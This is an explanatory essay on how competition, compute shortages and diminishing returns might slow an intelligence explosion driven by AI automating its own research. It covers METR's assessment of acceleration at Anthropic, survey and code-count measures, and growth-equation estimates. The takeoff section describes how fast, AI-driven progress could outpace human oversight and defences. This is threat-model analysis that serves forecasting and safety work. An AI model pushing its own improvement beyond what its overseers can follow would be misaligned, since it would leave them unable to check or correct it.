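# Brakes on an intelligence explosion: how competition between AI labs, limited compute and organisational limits might slow recursive improvement

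## The feedback loop and what could slow it

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI itself, that would fit years of advances into months or less. It would come from a feedback loop, usually called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more. A brake is anything that weakens this loop. For example, good ideas may get harder to find, chips may run short, and some work takes the same time however many researchers a company has.

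The statistician I. J. Good made the original argument for an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that outdoes the cleverest human at every intellectual activity, and he expected such machines to design all later ones. Because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, the first ultraintelligent machine would do it better than its makers had. Its successor would do it better still, and Good concluded that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

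I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, as the philosopher Chalmers (2010) reconstructs it in *The Singularity*, leads to a sequence of ever more intelligent machines, provided each one does what it is capable of. But the gains could shrink at each step. If they were ten points, then five, then two and a half, halving forever, they would add up to only twenty. For machines to get far beyond human ability, more intelligence has to bring a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. There must also be no "defeaters", such as a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate effort to prevent it. Diminishing returns count against the thesis, while a decision to hold back is a defeater. Chalmers concedes that a shortage of resources could be treated either as an objection to the thesis or as a defeater.

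In the feedback loop, AI models do research that yields better models, and these amount to a larger research workforce. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, estimates how large that workforce could be. OpenAI alone has the chips to generate about ten trillion tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes) a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in doing roughly a day of human work. At that rate, OpenAI's chips could do the work of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands of people that leading companies employ. The estimate assumes that a model as good as an expert researcher would need no more computing power to run than today's models do, which nobody knows yet.

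### How a company makes a frontier model

A frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, begins with ideas such as a change to the network's design, a new source of training data or a better way of scoring answers. Researchers test these ideas on small models, because full-size trials cost too much, and extrapolate from the results. The company then commits to a large training run, which can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. During this run, the model learns from an enormous body of text. It then goes through post-training, a series of shorter rounds that teach it to follow instructions, reason through problems and use tools. After testing, the company releases the model to customers, often when its own researchers have already been using it for some time.

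The work is less orderly than these stages suggest. Nathan Lambert, who has trained open language models, described it in *State of play of AI progress*, published in his newsletter Interconnects in April 2025. Researchers poke around in data, build intuitions and launch big runs on a hunch. In post-training, they train many intermediate versions, and sometimes merge them, to add new abilities without damaging old ones. While building a model called Tülu 3, Lambert's team found that a small set of artificial instruction-following examples also improved its mathematics, which no one had been aiming for.

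All of this uses computing power, or compute, and the kind matters. Training compute goes into the runs that produce a released model. Experimental compute goes into trying out ideas before or outside those runs. Inference compute runs finished models, whether they are answering customers or working as automated researchers. Final training runs are a small part of research compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10% of its research compute on final training runs and 90% on experiments. The paper reports no public data on how much inference compute labs devote to research. That gap matters because automated researchers would run on this kind of compute.

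### From feedback to explosion

"Recursive self-improvement" has no agreed meaning. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collected terms from more than two dozen publications since Good's and found that most authors coined their own, which others seldom reused. A note from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes how people now use the phrase. Some apply it whenever models help to build better models. Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reserve it for a system that can design its own successor without help. People who agree on the facts can therefore disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun.

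Four distinct situations hide behind the phrase.

Weak feedback is the mildest form of the feedback loop, and it is common in technology. For example, better chips run better chip-design software. A coding assistant that saves researchers time is another example, and it can speed up progress once without speeding it up again. It also need not lead to full automation, because an assistant may write all the code and still be poor at choosing which experiment to run.

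Full automation means that AI can make research advances as good as those of human researchers, at the same cost and without their help. Cunningham and colleagues show that full automation need not lead to an intelligence explosion, although Good thought it would. If each advance makes the next one much harder to find, a growing automated workforce can still produce slower and slower progress.

Self-sustaining acceleration is progress that keeps speeding up even when human labour, chips and other outside inputs stop growing. Whether it happens depends on elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a one per cent change in another. Take algorithmic efficiency, which rises as researchers find ways to reach a given level of ability with less training compute. A one per cent rise in efficiency affects the flow of further improvements by two paths. One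 is direct: past discoveries make new ones easier or harder. The other runs through the models, since higher efficiency makes them more capable and more capable models do more research. The strength of the second path is the product of its two links, so the condition is:

direct effect + (effect of efficiency on capability × effect of capability on research) > 1

Suppose, for illustration, that the direct effect is 0.3 and that a 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by 0.5%. If a 1% gain in capability then speeds up research by 1.2%, the total is 0.3 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.9. Progress continues, but its growth rate falls. If the models become more useful and the 1.2% rises to 1.6%, the total is 1.1 and the growth rate climbs. At exactly 1, growth is steady and exponential. Partial automation would be enough to reach this threshold if the feedback were strong enough.

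Even this does not guarantee an intelligence explosion, because the elasticities can change along the way. Suppose that training a model involves two kinds of computation, each using half of the chips, and that AI is good at speeding up only one of them. If AI eliminates the computation needed for that kind, training becomes twice as efficient, but then stops improving because the other half remains. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a "growth spurt" and think such spurts are likely. Each trip around the loop may also take some minimum time. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that progress would then settle into a faster but steady exponential. Some economists use "intelligence explosion" only for a mathematical model in which capability becomes infinite at a finite date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this. The looser sense, in which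 years of progress happen in months, is the one that matters to governments and safety teams.

### Fast and slow takeoff

Takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts months or less, and a slow one lasts years or more. The best-known test is the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's 2018 definition, which appears in Cunningham's survey. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and fast if the one-year doubling happens without an earlier four-year one. Even a slow takeoff would involve rapid growth. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, whereas the world economy was taking about fifteen years to double when the economist Robin Hanson wrote about the subject in 2008.

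Speed matters because many protections against dangerous AI run at human pace. An AI system might help design a virus and a vaccine equally quickly, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to patient after patient. Chan and colleagues use this example to argue that faster progress can favour threats over defences even when AI helps both sides. They also expect oversight to suffer, because people who do less of the research have fewer chances to notice that something is wrong and lose the expertise to do so. A slow takeoff would let society learn from the failures of moderately powerful systems before it faces very powerful ones. Ord points out that bigger jumps between releases would remove that chance.

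Faster progress also widens the gap between competitors. If the leader moves at ten times today's pace, a company three months behind trails by two and a half years of progress at today's pace.

AI could also speed up safety research, and it might become superhuman in mathematics or hacking long before it is superhuman in general, which would leave time to respond. But laws, inspections and emergency plans take years to set up. If a fast takeoff is a serious possibility, most preparation has to come before anyone knows whether it will happen.

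### Why software is the worrying route

AI can speed up its own progress by improving hardware or software. New chip designs, factories and data centres take years, and Ord estimates that developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines would take decades. Software improvements include better algorithms, data and code, and a company can use an improved model for further research almost as soon as it exists. A software intelligence explosion is one that comes from software alone, with the stock of chips roughly fixed.

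The software route is also harder to see from outside, because a lab can automate much of its research before it releases anything. A data centre is easier to notice because it is large and uses a lot of electricity.

The shortest loops are not necessarily the dangerous ones, though. An AI agent can take only seconds to rewrite the program that gives it tools and instructions, but Ord expects the gains to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. Each round of improving the model itself still takes months and requires chips for experiments.

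### The case for brakes

Lambert's essay was a reply to *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In the scenario, very strong coding agents develop into research agents and multiply the pace of AI research, by as much as a hundredfold within a few years. Lambert thought this very unlikely. Lambert granted that automated researchers are good at lowering a single number, such as a model's error in predicting text, and that this is useful. But much of progress, Lambert argued, comes from judgement about messy data, from lucky finds, and from the sort of idea that led someone to try training GPT-3. Recent gains have also depended heavily on growing compute, which gets more expensive, and labs are unlikely to give billions of dollars' worth of it to automated researchers working alone. Lambert also borrowed the "complexity brake" of Microsoft's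 co-founder Paul Allen: the closer science gets to understanding intelligence, the harder the next step becomes. So Lambert expected people and AI to do the research together for at least a few years, "not an autonomous take-off".

A commenter who thinks a software explosion is likely replied that *AI 2027* had already allowed for much of this. Its largest speed-ups arrive only once AI beats the best humans at the whole job of AI research, including messy data work. The disagreement is mainly about whether models can learn research judgement. If they can, the messiness of the work delays the explosion, but if they can't, or learn it very slowly, people remain the bottleneck.

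One of the essay's predictions now looks wrong. Lambert expected no obvious acceleration, but *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that in November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's models had made about two years of progress, at the earlier pace, in one year. Lambert's position has also changed. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, from March 2026, accepts that models are becoming central to their own development but argues that friction reduces the gains at each step. By October, in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) expected superhuman engineering of large computer systems within a few years, but still denied that this would make the models "dramatically different in nature". The remaining claim from the original argument is that faster engineering leaves other things in short supply, and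 it can be tested one shortage at a time.

The first question is how much AI already speeds up AI research, because that determines how strong the brakes would have to be. The second is whether returns diminish too quickly for the loop to sustain itself, even if everything else were plentiful. The third is compute, including whether experiments need so much of it that extra researchers would sit idle, how many chips the labs can get, and how they split them between research and customers. Some steps would stay slow however many workers were added, such as long training runs, collecting data from the physical world, and managers' decisions about who gets the chips. The effect of competition between labs is the hardest to judge. Dividing talent and chips among several companies may waste both, yet Lambert thought competition was probably the biggest driver of progress in 2025, and a company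 that fears losing has little reason to slow down. A forecast of fast or slow takeoff has to consider all of these factors together, since relieving one shortage may only expose the next.

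## Measuring how much AI already speeds up AI research

Before estimating any brake, a forecaster needs to know whether AI progress has already accelerated and how much of that is due to AI. People usually answer with a multiplier, such as "twice as fast", often without saying what has doubled. The number might describe how quickly a researcher gets through a day's tasks, how quickly a company finds better methods, or how quickly its models improve. These speedups can differ widely. In October 2026, Anthropic's staff thought AI made them about 12 times faster at their own work, while METR thought the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Both could be right, since a researcher who works 12 times faster still has to wait for chips.

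The measured speed-up also depends on the baseline. A comparison with an earlier year includes the effects of everything that made progress faster, including new staff and bigger data centres. Isolating AI's contribution would require a comparison with the same year without AI, which nobody can observe.

### Asking the researchers

The easiest method is a survey. In February 2026, the median answer among Anthropic's researchers was that Claude Opus 4.6 made them twice as productive. Todd's review of the evidence from that spring, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gives an average estimate of fourfold for the more powerful Mythos Preview. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that by October, estimates had reached 12-fold in informal Slack polls where staff voted with emoji.

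The rise in the answers may be informative even if every answer is inflated, but their level is harder to believe. Todd notes that heavy users of AI were more likely to respond, and cites an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that the true gain in the spring was about 1.6 rather than 4.

A controlled trial shows how wrong such answers can be. In 2025, METR had 16 experienced programmers work through 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, randomly allowing or forbidding AI on each one. They took 19% longer with AI, yet afterwards believed it had saved them about 20% of their time. The tools dated from early 2025, so the trial is a poor guide to what today's agents can do. But even on projects they knew well, the programmers were wrong about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down.

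Randomised trials avoid this problem by timing the work, but they are getting harder to run. When METR tried a follow-up, many programmers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. AI probably helped most on those tasks, so leaving them out makes the measured speedup too small. The tasks in these trials also take hours, whereas a research project takes months and may fail for reasons unrelated to how fast people write code.

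Some surveys ask instead whether a model could replace a researcher. Of 18 people whom Anthropic asked about Mythos Preview, one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. One changed answer would move the result by more than five percentage points. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey from Anthropic's February risk report and objected to the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no", and pointed out that AI could speed up research a great deal before it could replace anyone.

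### Counting code

Companies can count output instead of asking about it. Anthropic reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day into the company's software as in 2024. The figure was flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and climbed faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. Anthropic says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

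Merged code can increase much more than the pace of research. Suppose that merged code per engineer has risen fourfold. An experiment used to take ten working days: four to write the code, and six to choose the idea, wait for the run and interpret the results. With AI, writing the code takes one day, so the experiment takes seven days and the engineer completes 10/7, or about 1.4, times as many. Merged code has still quadrupled because each experiment now comes with 2.8 times as much of it, including tests, charts and monitoring tools that engineers used to skip but can now produce quickly.

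Research also needs compute. Economists often model output with the Cobb–Douglas production function, which raises each input to a power and multiplies the results. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, both powers are one half. Then 1.4 times the labour with the same experimental compute makes methods improve √1.4, or about 1.2, times as fast. Models also improve because training compute grows. If better methods and growing training compute normally each contribute half of progress, the overall pace rises to (1 + 1.2)/2 = 1.1 times the old one.

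The same fourfold rise in code fits other stories just as well:

| What AI speeds up | Research labour | Progress in methods | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding only (four days become one) | 1.4× | 1.2× | 1.1× |
| Coding, and the other six days become three | 2.5× | 1.6× | 1.3× |
| Everything, fourfold | 4× | 2× | 1.5× |

Only the amount of code per experiment differs between the rows, so we can't tell from the code count alone whether research sped up by 10% or 50%. Even if researchers did everything four times faster, progress would be less than twice as fast. The equal weights are assumptions, and the gains are smaller if extra labour is a poor substitute for chips.

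The count can also mislead in the other direction. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and that they now try far more ideas. Some of those ideas will be good. Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold rise in merged code implies that coding agents alone more than double what an individual researcher gets done. His estimate covers only individual researchers' work, though, and the table shows how much of such a gain can be lost before it improves the models.

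OpenAI's figures look like a case of this. In *Grendel1209's Shortform*, LessWrong user Grendel1209 (2026) reviewed the company's November report on research acceleration. Code per contributor had grown about eightfold and researchers' use of AI had risen steeply since July, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost stopped growing. Grendel1209 took this as evidence against a doubling at Anthropic, since the two companies' models are close in capability. That evidence is weak, because a company can also progress faster by choosing better experiments. But the figures do suggest that something other than coding now limits the number of experiments.

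### Tracking what the models can do

A capability index measures the AI models rather than the researchers. The research group Epoch AI produces the best-known one, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), by combining the results of dozens of benchmarks into one score. If the scores of the best models rise by more points per year than before, progress has accelerated on the tasks that the benchmarks cover.

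Epoch AI found that the top score began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, around the time that labs started training models to reason at length before answering. That year's coding agents were too weak to explain the speedup. A break in the trend is therefore a sign that progress has accelerated, but identifying the cause requires separate evidence.

Labs can also train their models to do well on particular benchmarks, and Lambert argued in a 2025 essay that scores can then rise faster than general ability. Epoch AI examined four measures of capability and found that three accelerated around the arrival of reasoning models. The fourth, based on a test called WeirdML, did not. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that labs had not been training for such conditions. High scores can also overstate how usable the work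 is. METR found that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough attempt to combine these measures is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the arrangement. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time evaluators worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis. The evaluators saw scores for unreleased models but did not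 ask to try the models and were not given the chance.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 times or 3 times.

The public part of the case rests on AECI, Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. METR compared the trend in scores before and after October 2025 and found the later one 1.9 times as steep, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the analyst's choices, such as which models to include and what distribution of task difficulty to assume. When METR varied such choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

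When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later rise look steeper than it was, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

The estimate depends heavily on unreleased models, which METR dated by when each became available to most employees so that they could share a timeline with the public ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could see one jump, at Mythos Preview, and an otherwise unchanged pace. Adding the newer internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made a single jump much less plausible. But a combination of a jump and a faster pace still fits. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with a jump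 at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, and it matched the points well. For forecasting, it is more useful to debate how much of the change came from each, because a steeper slope keeps adding to progress while a jump happens only once.

METR lists other ways it could be wrong. Anthropic may have had an unusually slow stretch before late 2025, and its benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning models already solve most of the tasks and have little room to show improvement. It is also uncertain how far gains on tasks with clear answers carry over to open-ended work. In the other direction, full automation may be closer than the scores suggest.

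#### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic was allowed to redact anything that was not public, and it redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said this material could help other developers accelerate. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check.

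METR says that readers have to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. It disclosed that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions, and that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, after which a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. None of this makes the estimate wrong, but the published numbers alone are compatible with anything from a slight acceleration to nearly a tripling, and the confidence in "about two" comes from evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

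### How much of it is AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share, and one named hiring as probably the biggest factor.

The 80% is AI's share of the extra speed, not of all progress. If the pace went from 1 to 1.9, AI supplied about 0.7 of the additional 0.9, and without it Anthropic would have been moving at about 1.2 times the old rate. AI would then be making progress about 1.6 times as fast. The claim that AI has doubled the pace of research compares the current pace with the old rate, rather than with the rate Anthropic would have reached without AI.

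The main rival explanation is that Anthropic may simply have got the gains from large-scale training in reasoning a year or so after OpenAI. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist noted in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* in November 2026 that the acceleration of 2024 was mostly OpenAI's and did not show up in Anthropic's models. Anthropic had its own acceleration of about the same size in late 2025. The frontier as a whole had not sped up twice, and no one had credited coding agents with the first acceleration.

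This explanation fits METR's lower figure for all developers and its view that non-AI factors mattered in late 2025. It doesn't explain as well why METR, which has seen the internal data, thinks AI's share has grown since then. If the pace keeps rising as the models improve, catching up would be hard to accept as the cause, but a steady pace would fit either explanation.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much AI would have to multiply research labour to explain the speed-up. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw no redacted evidence. The calculation reverses the one in the table above. If methods and training compute normally contribute equally, doubling the overall pace without extra compute growth takes three times the progress in methods, because (1 + 3)/2 = 2. If labour and experimental compute are equally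 important, tripling progress in methods takes 3² = 9 times the research labour. Allowing for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it, Cotra gets a range of four to nine times. Easy ideas also run out faster when research speeds up, so the help from AI has to keep growing to maintain the new pace, and Cotra's best guess for the increase needed today is about ten times.

The figure of ten is close to the 12 from the Slack polls, which Cotra finds striking. But the agreement is weak evidence, because the polls are a poor measure and the ten depends on the equal weights and on METR's central estimate being right. At METR's lower figure of 1.3, if all of the gain comes from AI, the same formula gives a requirement of only 1.6 times the progress in methods and about 2.6 times the labour.

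However much AI speeds up research, it still mostly assists human researchers. METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although researchers described "signs of life".

### Pretraining loss

In late November, OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, so lower is better. Labs usually measure it after pretraining, the main training run, and before reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. OpenAI tested 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code. A model can't max out this test by solving every question, as it can with a benchmark.

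*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, fits two straight lines to the pretraining loss record. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which describe how loss falls as compute and data grow, predict a slowdown instead. Other ways of fitting the lines give ratios from four to ten.

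In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI's apparent sevenfold research speedup could instead be the result of fixing a long-standing problem with pretraining. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. In March 2026 it finished a model code-named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as the product of two years of research. After fixing such a problem, a company can apply the improvements that accumulated in the meantime and use compute that it could not use well before. Loss would then drop steeply for a while even if nobody was working any faster. gw does not claim that this is certainly what happened, only that it should be the default explanation until someone rules it out.

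Higher capability scores can also come from more compute rather than better research. Todd raised this possibility about Mythos Preview, which cost about five times as much to use as earlier models and may have been about five times larger. An evaluator needs to know how much training compute each model took to work out how much of the gain came from higher algorithmic efficiency. METR saw estimates of algorithmic efficiency at Anthropic but could not publish them.

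It is also unclear why capability indices show no break in trend when OpenAI's loss began to fall sharply. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a possible explanation from a METR research note of 5 December. Besides differing in loss, models differ in how well they use a long answer to reason and correct themselves. Getting better at this can raise benchmark scores while barely changing loss, and OpenAI's models have relied on the two kinds of progress in different proportions over time.

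*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports a similar result at Anthropic, where large-scale reinforcement learning brought big gains on Epoch's index but almost no improvement in loss. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, published Anthropic's loss curve in response to a proposal to use loss in setting limits on AI development. METR thinks Anthropic's loss has also fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept improving while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies used different text, so their loss values aren't directly comparable. Loss is therefore good evidence about pretraining but little evidence about the rest of the work.

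### Anthropic's threshold

The estimate matters for Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to what the company's models can do and includes a threshold for progress that AI has dramatically accelerated. According to Cotra, the version in force since July 2026 sets two conditions for this threshold. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the cause must plausibly be AI's automation of research rather than growth in compute or other inputs.

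According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic's August 2026 risk report said that AI had made research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two, and that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into the company's products. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low. It was less confident in that rating than before because the models had saturated its best task-based tests, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists.

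METR read a private version of the report, which was less definite. In it, Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just under two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the acceleration might plausibly have passed two already. Using figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

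In early November, Anthropic said in its stock-market listing documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already met it. On 10 November, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

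The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the range of 1.1 to 2.9, so no available measurement could have shown which side of the threshold Anthropic was on in August. Allowing expectations to count is a sensible response because it lets the company act before the evidence is conclusive, but it also makes the decision depend on internal forecasts, which outsiders cannot check.

Those forecasts depend on what might slow the work down. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, and no sign of strongly diminishing returns. Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks. Even a year without bottlenecks would be far from enough to show that the acceleration can sustain itself. To judge whether it can, outsiders have to rely on public evidence of how quickly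 research gets harder.

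## Estimating diminishing returns to research

Research has diminishing returns when each advance makes the next one harder to find. To estimate how strong this effect is in AI, forecasters compare how fast research effort has grown with how fast software has improved. If doubling the effort more than doubles software quality, automated researchers could in principle keep accelerating progress on a fixed stock of chips. If quality less than doubles, each round of improvement takes longer than the last.

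### Why ideas get harder to find

Lambert borrowed the term "complexity brake" from Paul Allen, who was disputing a prediction by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil had predicted that technology would speed up so much that the 21st century would bring 20,000 years of progress at the then-current rate. Allen and Mark Greaves answered that closer study of the brain kept revealing more variation among its neurons, so understanding it was "getting harder as we learn more" (quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress*, 2011). According to AI Impacts' outline, *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, Allen doubted that human-level AI would arrive by 2045. He thought the software would require a detailed science of the brain, a way of copying brains, or an equivalent built from scratch. AI companies have since made rapid progress by building from scratch, with little help from neuroscience, so Allen's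 example now looks weak, but the same pattern appears in fields unrelated to the brain.

The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb documented diminishing returns to research in a 2020 paper, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. According to Chan and colleagues' summary, fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development needed far more researchers over time to keep progressing at the same rate. AI research also uses up its easy gains. Removing duplicated text from training data and correcting a bad balance between model size and training data are each improvements a lab can make only once.

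These fields kept progressing because their workforces kept growing. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow 100-fold. Chan and colleagues expect that, at the current pace of efficiency improvements, a fully automated AI workforce could grow that much in months or years. It is unclear whether the workforce would grow faster than the work gets harder.

### The growth equation

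Chan and colleagues model this race with a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

- A is the quality of AI software. If this year's methods need a third of last year's compute for the same performance, A has tripled.
- dA/dt is the speed at which A rises.
- E is effective research labour, which means the number of researchers adjusted for how good they are.
- λ (lambda) describes how much extra labour helps at any one time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Below 1, they partly duplicate one another's work.
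- β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find as A rises.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software quality, E^λ / A^β. If β is 1 and the workforce stays the same, each doubling of A halves the growth rate. Growth in the number of human researchers has offset this.

After full automation, the size of the workforce depends on the software. Suppose every improvement reduces the compute needed to run models. Doubling A then lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers, so E = kA, where k is a constant. Substituting kA for E gives a growth rate of k^λ × A^(λ−β). As the software improves, growth speeds up if λ is larger than β, because the exponent is positive, and slows down if λ is smaller. The returns to research effort, r, are the ratio λ/β, so growth speeds up when r is above 1.

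Improvements can also make models cheaper to train, which gives the company better researchers as well as more of them. Chan and colleagues assume that this increases the effective workforce in the same proportion, but call the assumption "potentially questionable".

A toy example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows how progress can accelerate even as ideas get harder to find. A fixed set of chips runs one automated researcher, which writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double its efficiency. After two months, the chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling needs six papers and the one after it needs 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows, and r is about 0.6. If the later doublings need only 3 and 4.5 papers, they take 1.5 and about 1.1 months, so progress accelerates, and r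 is about 1.7. If this second pattern continued forever, efficiency would become infinite after eight months, so the equation must stop applying at some point.

Progress can still be fast when r is below 1. Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, calculates that if r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month, software would improve about 30-fold in a little under a year, even though progress would be slowing throughout.

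### Estimating r from past research

The simplest estimate of r is a ratio of growth rates. If the number of researchers in a field doubles every year and the efficiency of its software doubles every eight months, efficiency doubles 1.5 times for each doubling of researchers, so r is 1.5. This estimate works only if both quantities have grown steadily for some time.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, applied a more careful version of this method to three subfields of AI. They used counts of published papers as a stand-in for research effort and took estimates of efficiency growth from earlier studies. Their central estimates of r range from about 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning, and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, the only interval entirely above 1.

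These intervals leave out some important sources of error. Language models rely on "residual connections", a design feature inspired by work in computer vision, so measuring research effort by papers about language misses some of the work behind these models. Adding all of computer vision would count a lot of irrelevant work. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average rate of software progress for each subfield, so they had to assume that the pace was constant. The arrival of reasoning models may have changed it.

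Computer chess has a much better record of progress, because the ratings of chess programs show how good they were at each date. An earlier study of chess put r at 0.83, with an interval of roughly 0.5 to 1.1, so a field with some of the best data has a central estimate below 1. Forethought also collected estimates of 1.1 for linear programming, a method of optimisation, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. It gives all of these less weight than computer vision because they have less in common with frontier AI. That is reasonable, but r can vary a lot between kinds of software, and it is hard to know which kind future AI research will resemble.

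### How soon progress could be ten times faster

Chan and colleagues used Ho and Whitfill's results to work out how quickly progress would accelerate after full automation. Averaged across the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so r is about 1.4. The calculation then has four steps:

1. The growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β), or A^0.39. Each doubling of software quality therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, which is about 1.31.
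2. Each doubling takes 1/1.31, or about 76%, as long as the last.
3. For the growth rate to rise tenfold, A has to double log₂(10)/0.39 times, which is about 8.5. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine.
4. Software improvements currently double training efficiency about every 4.5 months. If the first doubling takes that long, nine doublings take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9)/(1 − 0.76), or about 17 months.

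The ninth doubling would take only about two weeks. At that point, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

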